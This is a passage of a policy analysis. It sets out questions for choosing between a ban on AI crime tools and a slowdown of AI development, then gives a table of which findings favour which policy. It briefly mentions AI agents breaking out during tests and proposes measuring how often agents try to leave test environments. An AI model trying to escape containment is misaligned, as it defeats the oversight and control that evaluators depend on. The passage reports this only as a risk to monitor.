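1. **Does someone intend the harm?** If so, and the police or a hosting company can reach that person or their supplier, a ban may help. If nobody intends it, as with the break-ins during tests, a ban on crime tools will not.
2. **Would a narrower rule deal with what remains?** Requiring companies to contain their tests, report incidents and pay for damage costs much less than slowing all development. A government should try this first if the harm would be small enough to repair.
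3. **Are protections improving as fast as models?** Evaluators can track how often agents try to leave a test environment, how much expert work it takes to defeat safeguards, and how long hospitals take to install repairs. If these measures improve with each new generation of models, there is less need for a slowdown.
4. **Would the slowdown last long enough?** Suppose reliable containment is 18 months away and models that could defeat present methods are 12 months away. The slowdown must then add at least six months. By the AI Futures Project's estimates, a 60-to-90-day wait would add about two and a 15% cap on research about 12, so only the cap would be enough.
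5. **Would foreign developers cancel the effect?** If they would catch up before the protections were ready, the government needs an agreement with them, or has to accept a shorter slowdown.
6. **Is the expected harm prevented larger than the benefits lost?** People who put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and at 10% may answer differently even if they agree on everything else.

The answers will change, so the government should ask again at least as often as a new generation of models appears.

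| Findings | Policy they favour |
|---|---|
| Identifiable sellers and users cause most of the harm, the ban removes more crime than it displaces, and containment keeps up with new models | A ban alone |
| Most of the harm comes from development itself or from capable models that nobody means to misuse, protections are falling behind, a slowdown would last long enough to fix them, and the ban has failed to reduce crime | A slowdown alone |
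| Crime tools do serious harm that a ban can reduce, and protections against unintended harm are also falling behind but could catch up during a delay | Both |
| Unintended harm is growing, but foreign developers would cancel the effect of a slowdown | A ban if it reduces crime, stricter containment, and negotiations for a joint slowdown |
| Criminals replace banned tools at once, and containment is working | Neither, with the money going to better defences |
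| Nobody can yet tell whether protections are keeping up | A ban if it reduces crime, monitoring that would make a later slowdown possible, and a short waiting period if the benefits lost are small |
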